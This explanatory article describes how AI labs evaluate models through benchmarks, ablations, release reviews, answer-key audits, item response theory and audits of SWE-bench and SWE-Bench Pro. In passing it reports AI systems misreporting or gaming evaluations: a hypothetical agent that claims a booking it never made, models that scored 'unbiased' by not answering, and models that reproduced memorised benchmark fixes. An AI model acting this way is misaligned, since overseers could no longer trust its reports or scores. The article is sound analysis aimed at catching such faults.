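# How AI Labs Decide Whether a Model Is Better: Benchmarks, Human Evaluation and Ablation Studies

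## What evaluation teams measure, and which decisions rest on it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta keep changing their models during development, for example by using new data, a different network design or another way of rewarding good answers. Not every change helps, so they use evaluation to find out which ones did.

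An evaluation, or eval, gives a model an input and scores what the model does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The public sees benchmark scores when a company releases a new model and publishes its results beside those of competitors. Most evaluation happens earlier and in private, and the company's researchers use the results to decide what to build next. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, says in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that without evals a lab would "blindly throw the model out into the world" and leave its customers to discover what it is good at.

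The large closed companies publish little about this internal work. The fullest accounts come from developers that release their models and methods openly, such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Hugging Face, and from the few times a closed company has described its own practice.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a travel company wants an AI agent that books flights. An agent is a model that works through many steps, calling tools such as a search function or a database. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) uses a flight-booking agent to explain some of the terms evaluators use.

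A *task* is one test item with defined success criteria. Here a customer asks for the cheapest morning flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 3 March, and the agent succeeds if the right reservation exists at the end. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so evaluators run several trials of each task. The *scaffold* is the tools, prompts and control loop that let the model act as an agent. It passes the customer's message to the model, runs the model's searches and feeds back the results. The *harness* is the surrounding software that runs the tasks, records the trials and collects the scores. It should start every trial from a clean copy of the airline's database, because a reservation left over from an earlier attempt could make a failed trial look like a success. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls and visible reasoning.

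The agent finishes by telling the customer that it has booked the flight. Whether it passes depends on the *grader*, the code, other model or person that scores the trial. A grader that reads only the agent's last message will record a success even if the database contains no reservation, which a grader that queries the database would catch. Anthropic calls the final state of the database the *outcome*, to distinguish it from what the agent wrote.

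Checking the database is safer, but it still depends on someone having written the right criteria. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, under the benchmark's rules, even though it had found a loophole in the airline's policy and a better solution for the customer.

The score from such a test depends on both the model and the scaffold. If a lab swaps in a new model and rewrites the scaffold between tests, it cannot tell which change raised the score.

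### From first experiment to release

The builders of Heron, an invented model, start evaluating before they train the full-size model. They must choose an architecture (the layout of the network) and a mixture of training data, and trying every option at full size would be too expensive. So they train small models that differ in one respect, such as the share of computer code in the data, and compare the scores. This kind of controlled experiment is called an *ablation*.

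The Open Evals team at Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, warns in its guidebook that the choice of test tasks determines what builders optimise for. Builders run the tests many times, so the tests must be quick and use little compute, and their signal has to stand out from the noise. The tests also have to suit a very weak model, because after a short training run a small model can seldom write out a correct answer and has not yet learned to choose between options marked A to D. Open Evals therefore recommends comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each possible answer. Heron's builders rely on this kind of evidence, from models that no customer will ever use, to decide which data and which architecture to keep.

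Meta describes a similar progression across whole generations of models. It presented Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, as the first step on a "scaling ladder". Fortune (2026) reported that each generation is meant to validate the last before Meta trains a larger one.

Then the big run begins with *pretraining*, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text from a collection that covers much of the internet. Heron's team runs evals on *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, to see whether the model is still learning and whether a spike or some other fault has set it back. If something has, the team must decide whether to let the run go on or resume from an earlier checkpoint. Many developers then add a shorter phase, *mid-training*, which gives extra weight to high-quality data, and they must again choose a checkpoint before it starts.

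*Post-training* makes a model trained on a great deal of text useful to people, mostly by showing it good answers and then rewarding it for producing more of them. Yann Dubois, who co-leads OpenAI's Post-training Frontiers team, described this stage in a May 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). Separate teams at OpenAI work on improving particular uses, such as coding. Dubois's team decides which of their improvements go into the final run, and perhaps only half of the teams have theirs included in a given release. It also provides experiments on something representative of the final model, so that the other teams do not tune their work against the wrong thing. A cycle of changes takes days at this stage, near the end of the pipeline, but can take months at the beginning.

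By now Heron exists in several versions, and the lab must pick one to ship, which can be awkward. In an example from Dubois, a user asks the model to change a file but mistypes its name. A model that is extremely good at following explicit instructions will try to change the wrong file, while a person would probably notice the mistake. If one version of Heron does better on tests of following instructions literally and another does better on tests of guessing what the user meant, the lab has to decide how much each behaviour counts before it can say which version is better. A lab that simply averages the two scores gives them equal weight, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice.

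Staff opinion is a poor substitute for the tests. Dubois says that staff at OpenAI alternate between enthusiasm and doubt about each promising model, so their mood at launch depends on when in that cycle the launch falls.

The chosen version still has to pass the lab's release review, which compares it with the model it will replace. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card (the summary a developer publishes with a model), reports one such comparison. On automated tests of safety policy, where a lower score is better, the new model scored 1.35 percentage points lower than its predecessor for text and 5.45 points lower across languages. Needless refusals rose by 0.25 points, and its score for tone when refusing fell by 3.31 points. Google marked the drop in tone as a regression, judged that it did not affect overall safety, and released the model.

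A few weeks after Heron's launch, users complain that it has got worse. An engineer may have changed a prompt or the software that serves the model, or the users may have had a run of bad luck. To find out, the lab can rerun the tasks it used before launch and compare the results. According to Anthropic, a team without such tasks has to wait for complaints and reproduce each fault by hand, and it cannot separate a real decline from noise. It could show two versions to different groups of users, which is called A/B testing, but this takes days or weeks. OpenAI has tried to do some of this checking before release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used de-identified conversations from an earlier model's traffic to estimate how often safety-relevant behaviour would occur in real use.

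### Capability evals and regression evals

Heron's builders need tests that the model mostly fails and tests that it almost never fails. A *capability eval* measures what the model can do at the edge of its ability. Anthropic advises starting with a low pass rate, because a test that the model already passes leaves no room to show improvement. If Heron solves 30% of a new set of difficult itineraries, the team has something to work on. A *regression eval* measures whether the model can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should stay near 100%. If Heron's pass rate on simple bookings drops from 100% last month to 90% now, something has broken.

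Even a low pass rate should be above zero. Anthropic warns that when a current model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the cause is more often a broken specification or grader than the task being too hard for the model. A reference solution, which is a worked answer that passes all the graders, proves that the task can be solved.

As models improve, capability evals reach saturation, the point where a model passes nearly every solvable task and the score no longer separates good models from better ones. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, says in *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a February 2026 Latent Space podcast, that benchmarks become popular while models get perhaps 20% of the tasks right, and that near the top a further gain of 0.1% means almost nothing. Qodo, a company that sells code review, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 for a similar reason. It had tested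 the model on writing code in a single step, but the model had improved on longer and more complex work. Qodo saw the difference after it built new tests.

A capability eval that a model already passes in full can still serve as a regression eval, and Anthropic recommends reusing it that way. A lab most needs its regression suite while it is improving something else, because improving one behavior can make another worse. Anthropic faced this problem while teaching Claude when to search the web. A team that tests only whether the model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything. So the developers tested both questions that call for a search, such as those about the weather, and questions the model can answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. They revised the prompts and the eval many times to get the balance right.

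### Who does the measuring

After trying several ways of organising this work, Anthropic settled on having dedicated evals teams own the core infrastructure while domain experts and product teams write most of the tasks and run the evaluations. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, because it believes the people closest to users know best what success looks like. A drawback is that people write much of the test used to evaluate their own work.

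OpenAI combines in-house researchers with hired experts. To clean up a popular coding benchmark, its Frontier Evals and human data teams hired almost a hundred software engineers to check whether the tasks were fair, with three judging each problem independently. For GDPval, a test of professional office work, OpenAI recruited people from the relevant professions to write tasks, reference answers and scoring guides. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) reports that other internal teams have built dozens of "contextual" evals, each for one product or workflow.

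Google DeepMind separates developers from evaluators more strictly. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes automated and human evaluations that monitor the model's progress continuously during and after training. A group outside the development team runs separate assurance evaluations. *Gemini* (2023) says that this usually happens at the end of a major training run and that the test data is kept from the developers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) calls these evaluations "arms-length" and says that developers receive the high-level findings but not the individual prompts, so they cannot fit the model to those prompts. The results go to a Responsibility & Safety Council that reviews the release. Google describes this separation for matters such as content policy and unfair bias, but not for the coding and reasoning scores in its release tables. Meta also has specialist safety teams. Meta (2026)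 credits its safety report on Muse Spark to a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and an AI security team.

Dubois says that most people in the field assume the way to improve a model is to train it more, and that they underrate the work of finding faults and measuring whether a change has fixed them. That work is also slow. BBQ, a published benchmark of social bias, took eight people six months to build. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that one of the company's best engineers spent an uninterrupted week just getting it to run.

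### What "ground truth" means here

In machine learning, ground truth usually means a correct answer that is already known, such as the label on a photograph or the reservation in the airline's database. The researcher compares the model's answer with it and counts the errors. Nobody has such an answer for whether Heron is better than the model before it, and no instrument measures a model's quality directly. The lab still has to decide by next week which data to keep and which version to ship, so it chooses a set of measurements and acts on them as if they were the truth about quality.

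Open Evals argues that nobody can say a model is the best at a complex capability, only that it did best on certain samples "that we hope are a good proxy for this capability, without any guarantee".

Anthropic's work with the BBQ benchmark shows how easily a proxy can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure. BBQ gives a bias score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, and the team took this for progress. Then one of the benchmark's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions. The models were not answering, which made them appear unbiased but also made them useless. The score was calculated correctly, but counting the answered questions would have caught the mistake.

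Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Brand reports repeated cases in which a model solved a problem correctly and the expert who wrote it had the wrong answer. Tests can also change. Google DeepMind keeps refining its internal safety tests and warns that the scores on one model card are therefore not directly comparable with those on earlier cards.

Labs can look for firmer evidence in actual use, and at the frontier they often have to. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recalls the week in February 2026 when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Their headline benchmark scores differed too little to settle which model to use, so people found out by working with them. Anthropic lists ground truth on how agents perform as a strength of monitoring a live product, and a lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness. Both can be true because the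 logs record what real users asked and what the model did, but someone still has to judge whether the model did it well.

Using a model can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model built for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added closer monitoring before restoring access to a limited group.

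## How a benchmark is designed

Suppose Heron's builders want to know whether their model reasons well about science. Any questions they write can only be a proxy for that ability. Psychologists had the same problem measuring traits such as personality, and AI researchers have borrowed their term *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

Designers follow roughly the same steps. They state the ability they want to measure, decide which tasks represent it, and write or collect those tasks. They prepare reference solutions and ask independent experts to check them. Then they remove tasks that are too easy, keep some of the rest private, and run the benchmark on current models. Mistakes in the first two steps are the hardest to notice later, because the benchmark still produces scores that look normal.

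### From an ability to a set of tasks

Benchmark designers have to pick a specific ability to measure, then choose a task and a scoring rule to go with it. A goal like "reasons well about science" is too vague to test, because it might mean recalling facts, deriving a result from principles or spotting the flaw in an experiment, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer school word problems, and the final answer must match the key exactly. Under such a strict rule, a model that reasons correctly can still lose marks for writing its answer in an unexpected format, so the score partly measures formatting.

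Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how published benchmarks handle these choices. They started with 46,114 papers up to 2024 from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from easily available datasets, and another 27% took some of them that way, which can skew a test unintentionally. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model handles harder numbers. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence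 of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The reviewers judged what the papers reported, so they would rate a careful benchmark poorly if its write-up lacked detail. They also disagreed with each other, and agreement on the 46 papers that two people coded averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review could not cover the private benchmarks that labs use for most of their decisions.

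### GPQA: questions for experts

For science, Heron's builders could copy GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer the questions, as did skilled people from outside the field, who could use the whole web and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%.

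If non-specialists can't answer a question with a search engine, the answer is probably not on a web page. The question writer's answer is probably right if a second specialist reaches it independently. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because either specialist could be wrong. The specialists' score rises from 65% to 74% when the mistakes they clearly recognised afterwards are discounted, which still leaves about a quarter of the answers in doubt.

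Labs therefore usually report GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the specialists agreed with the answer key. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, at most one of three people from outside the field answered each question correctly. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. As of 1 September 2026, Vals AI, which tests models independently, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. The aggregator LLM Reference's *GPQA* page lists a higher score of 96.4%, which the research organisation Epoch AI measured for Gemini 4 Argon in October.

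### Humanity's Last Exam: questions that defeat models

Leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a broad academic test, so for *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI set out to collect questions that those models could not answer. They offered $500,000 in prizes and drew questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries.

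Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' software put it to several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The software logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers then worked with the contributors to improve these questions, and the organisers published 2,500 of them. They also kept a private set to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public questions.

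This kind of filter makes a benchmark hard, but it also distorts comparisons with the models used for filtering. For example, suppose two equally good models, A and B, each answer 300 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with 150 in common. If the designers remove every question that A got right, A answers none of the remaining 700 correctly and B answers 150, or 21%, so a reader would conclude that B is far better.

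In practice A scores a little above zero, because models vary from run to run. When Phan and colleagues tested models on the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. The reasoning model o3-mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. It is hard to tell how much of that gap came from the filter, because o3-mini was also a newer model, and Grok 2, which was not used in the filtering either, scored only 3.0%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

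A lab runs a greater risk when it filters questions against its own current model, because its next model will look like an improvement even if it is no better. GPQA avoids this problem by having people rather than models decide which questions are hard enough.

Filtering out questions that models can already answer also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key and the models can solve 80% of the others. After filtering, 190 sound questions remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones remain too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

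### Wrong answer keys

Something like this seems to have happened to HLE. Its reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, later checked 321 chemistry and biology questions with an agent and outside experts. According to the summary of the audit in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, and the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos also traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions.

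Phan and colleagues ran their own audit and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. On a biology, chemistry and health subset the figure was about 18%, rising to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute with FutureHouse is therefore about how many experts must object before a question is flagged.

A larger check came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Some of the corrected questions had faults only in the worked solution. One question asked how often a program should accept a model's draft text if the same model both writes and checks it. In theory the program should always accept it, but the answer key gave "less than always" because different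 computing routines on the same kind of chip can produce slightly different numbers.

After the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%, narrowing the gap from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the questions whose wording or answer key changed, Gemini led by 19% to 14% before the corrections, but GPT-5.2 led by 52% to 49% after them. Zhai and colleagues used frontier models to help find and repair the errors, so the repairs may still favour answers that models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions.

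Scores on the original HLE have kept rising. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page with 55.5%. Other published scores are hard to compare with that one. Many leaderboards exclude tools such as web search and often mix scores from the full test with scores from its text-only part, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*.

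Experts can miss errors even when they have more time. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, made with financial support from OpenAI. Epoch AI once had reviewers recheck a random sample, and they found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Coding benchmarks have errors too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

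Errors in the answer key limit the score a perfect model can get. If 10 answers in the key to a 200-question test are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, because its correct answers to those ten questions are marked wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key on four of those questions, and answers all the others correctly, scores 97% and ranks above the perfect model. The effect is smaller among lower-scoring models. If the errors are unrelated to question difficulty, a true gap of 10 points shows up as about 9.5.

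GPQA Diamond has probably reached this region. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of its questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed only about nine questions. If the estimate is right, the model matched the answer key on about seven invalid questions. Luck would account for about four of those, and a badly worded question can still have an answer that a model can guess. The top ten models on Vals AI's list are less than five questions apart, so their order could easily depend on the invalid questions.

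### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on GPQA Diamond and 40% on HLE, which says more about the tests than about the model. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

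P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, so the question doesn't help compare them. If a is negative, weak models do better than strong ones, which often means the answer key is wrong.

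Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a method that uses item statistics to flag suspicious questions for experts to check. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The fault can be in the grading rather than the answer key, as with a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00".

Epoch AI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most of the models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks. But if one model has been tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new.

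The software starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Because the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts that they will score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 23% and 88% on an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3. The same gap in capability therefore produces a much larger difference in scores on the harder benchmark.

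The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of these estimates. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 (range 152.3 to 163.1) and Opus 4.7 at 156.3 (range 153.5 to 163.9). The ranges overlap almost completely, so the index does not reliably show which model is better.

The index also reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues, whose work Google DeepMind funded, found that several Claude models did better than predicted on coding and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. A lab choosing a model for coding couldn't see that difference from the single number. The newest benchmarks may look harder than they are, because few models have yet scored well on them. A point on the index also has no meaning outside it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the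 index with the evaluation group METR's measure, which ties a model's ability to how long its tasks take people. METR's measure is easier to interpret, but Epoch's approach can combine many more benchmarks.

The ranking seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) reports that a simpler formula without the discrimination term, fitted to individual tasks from a different mix of benchmarks, produced an ordering similar to Epoch's.

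### Saturation and replacement

The same curve helps explain why benchmarks become less useful over time. Once models are well above a test's difficulty, even a large improvement in ability adds only a point or two, which chance and errors in the answer key can hide. Developers also keep working on whatever a popular benchmark measures, and its questions may leak into training data.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest anyone has reached. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the uncertainty expected from a test of that size. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap disappears. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high saturation.

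The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends on a judgement about uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. With Vals AI's scores, this gives GPQA Diamond a saturation index of about 0.97 (very high), compared with about 0.64 (moderate) if all 198 questions are counted. When Akhtar and colleagues used full question counts across their sample, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

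Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Akhtar and colleagues recommend using larger tests, adding new questions regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have learned to do the task.

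Replacement benchmarks can also become too easy quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, and Fable 5 later reached 88%. Some of that rise may come from corrected answer keys, since Fable 5 was tested on the corrected version.

The usual remedy is to write harder questions, as HLE's makers did when MMLU became too easy for models. They also plan HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep correcting and extending. But experts find it increasingly difficult to write questions that are hard for models and still have answers they can check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures that nobody had solved, chosen from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in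 Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There is therefore no answer key that could be wrong, although someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%).

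## Automated scoring of coding and agent tasks

Code is easier to grade than most language model output, because a grader can run it. If Heron writes a function that sorts a list, a few lines of code can call it and check the result. Developers already write such checks, called unit tests, for their own programs, so benchmark designers can collect thousands of tasks that come with graders. But many of the problems with coding benchmarks arise because the developers wrote each test to check one particular change, not every correct way of making it.

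### How tests score a code change

SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, set the pattern for later benchmarks of this kind. It takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. A developer resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which included tests and was accepted by the project. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change. The developer's own fix, called the gold patch, serves as the reference solution.

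After the model has edited the code, the harness runs two groups of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the model fixed the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests are regression tests that pass both before and after the gold patch, so they check whether the model broke anything else. The edited code must pass every test in both groups. The model does not see the tests, since it could otherwise write code that passes them without fixing the bug.

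This works well when the tests match the issue. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, a user reports that a function crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1). The test calls the function with that input and checks the answer, so any correct fix will pass.

One task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, works poorly as a test. In the issue, a user reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy". The project's developers decided to retire the setting, and their test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they agreed on in a discussion that the model cannot read. A model that makes the setting work, as the user seems to want, therefore fails.

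### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to track whether its models could act autonomously in ways that might become dangerous. Some tasks were impossible, which made the models look less capable than they were, a serious flaw in a safety test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either measure.

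The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, 68.3% of the tasks were removed for these or other faults, and OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The new set was also easier overall, with fewer than 10% of its tasks taking a developer more than an hour, which could explain part of the rise.

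### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became the standard coding score in model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked behaviour that the issue never mentioned. The remaining seven had other problems.

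One of the strict tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that writes a correct fix but gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the issue describes only one.

The 2024 reviewers had looked for these faults but missed them. They did not know that a strong model kept failing, which is what guided the second group.

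The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points, or about 13 tasks, above the best model's score at the time. The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI picked because o3 had trouble with them. Estimating the overall rate would take a representative sample, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. In a separate audit, Wang, Xu and He found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 13.6% of tasks, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

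Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the 83.6% ceiling with a score of 95.5%, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the companies' own documents. The model therefore failed about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. A capable model can sometimes guess what a hidden test requires from the conventions in the surrounding code, or it can remember the answer from training.

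OpenAI had already seen signs of memorization in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, has tests that require an "edit_only" parameter that the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches, and a model grader rated how much each answer revealed. All three models could reproduce parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the developers had added when it was given a fragment of one issue. Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a code comment from the lines that a fix had changed. Gemini recited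 details of an issue and its fix when given only the task's ID.

GPT-5 could see the gold patches while it asked its questions, so it might have revealed answers. OpenAI used a second model grader to check the strongest cases for such leaks and read the published examples manually. It also found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen in training, but it did not estimate how much this raises scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro.

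### Tests that accept wrong fixes

An audit that starts from failed tasks is good at finding tests that are too strict, but it mostly misses tests that are too lenient, because models pass those. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-stage method for finding and strengthening lenient tests. The software first finds the code that the gold patch affects and writes tests for any part the existing tests do not reach. It then generates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%.

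*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a similar figure, 26.8%. For each patch that had passed, an automated auditor tried to write a test that the patch would fail but the gold patch would pass.

Both percentages may be somewhat too high. The gold patch is only one correct solution, and a test built around it can fail another correct solution over a harmless difference. The SWE-ABS researchers found this problem in their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed those tests before counting. Making a test suite stricter can reintroduce the fault that OpenAI's reviewers had tried to remove.

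### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and to make it less likely that models could rely on memorised solutions. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. The 731 public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code. Scale expected these licences to discourage labs from training on the projects. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale holds back the remaining 858. Its engineers added a list of requirements to each vague issue instead of discarding it. The fixes are also larger, averaging 107 lines across four files.

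At first the best model, GPT-5, scored 23.3% on the public set. In Scale's comparison, its score fell from 23.1% on public code to 14.9% on the startups' private code. The model may have been trained on some of the public code, or the private code may have been harder. Within eight months the top score on the public set had reached 80.3%. Outside observers had also moved to the new benchmark, including the Center for AI Safety, whose *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains why its public dashboard switched.

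OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts. Agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading nearby code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so more may be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

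A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so at least 56 passes, or 7.7 percentage points of the score, came from broken tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, which raises the minimum to 105 passes, or 14.4 points. The real figures are probably higher, because the model is unlikely to have solved every sound task.

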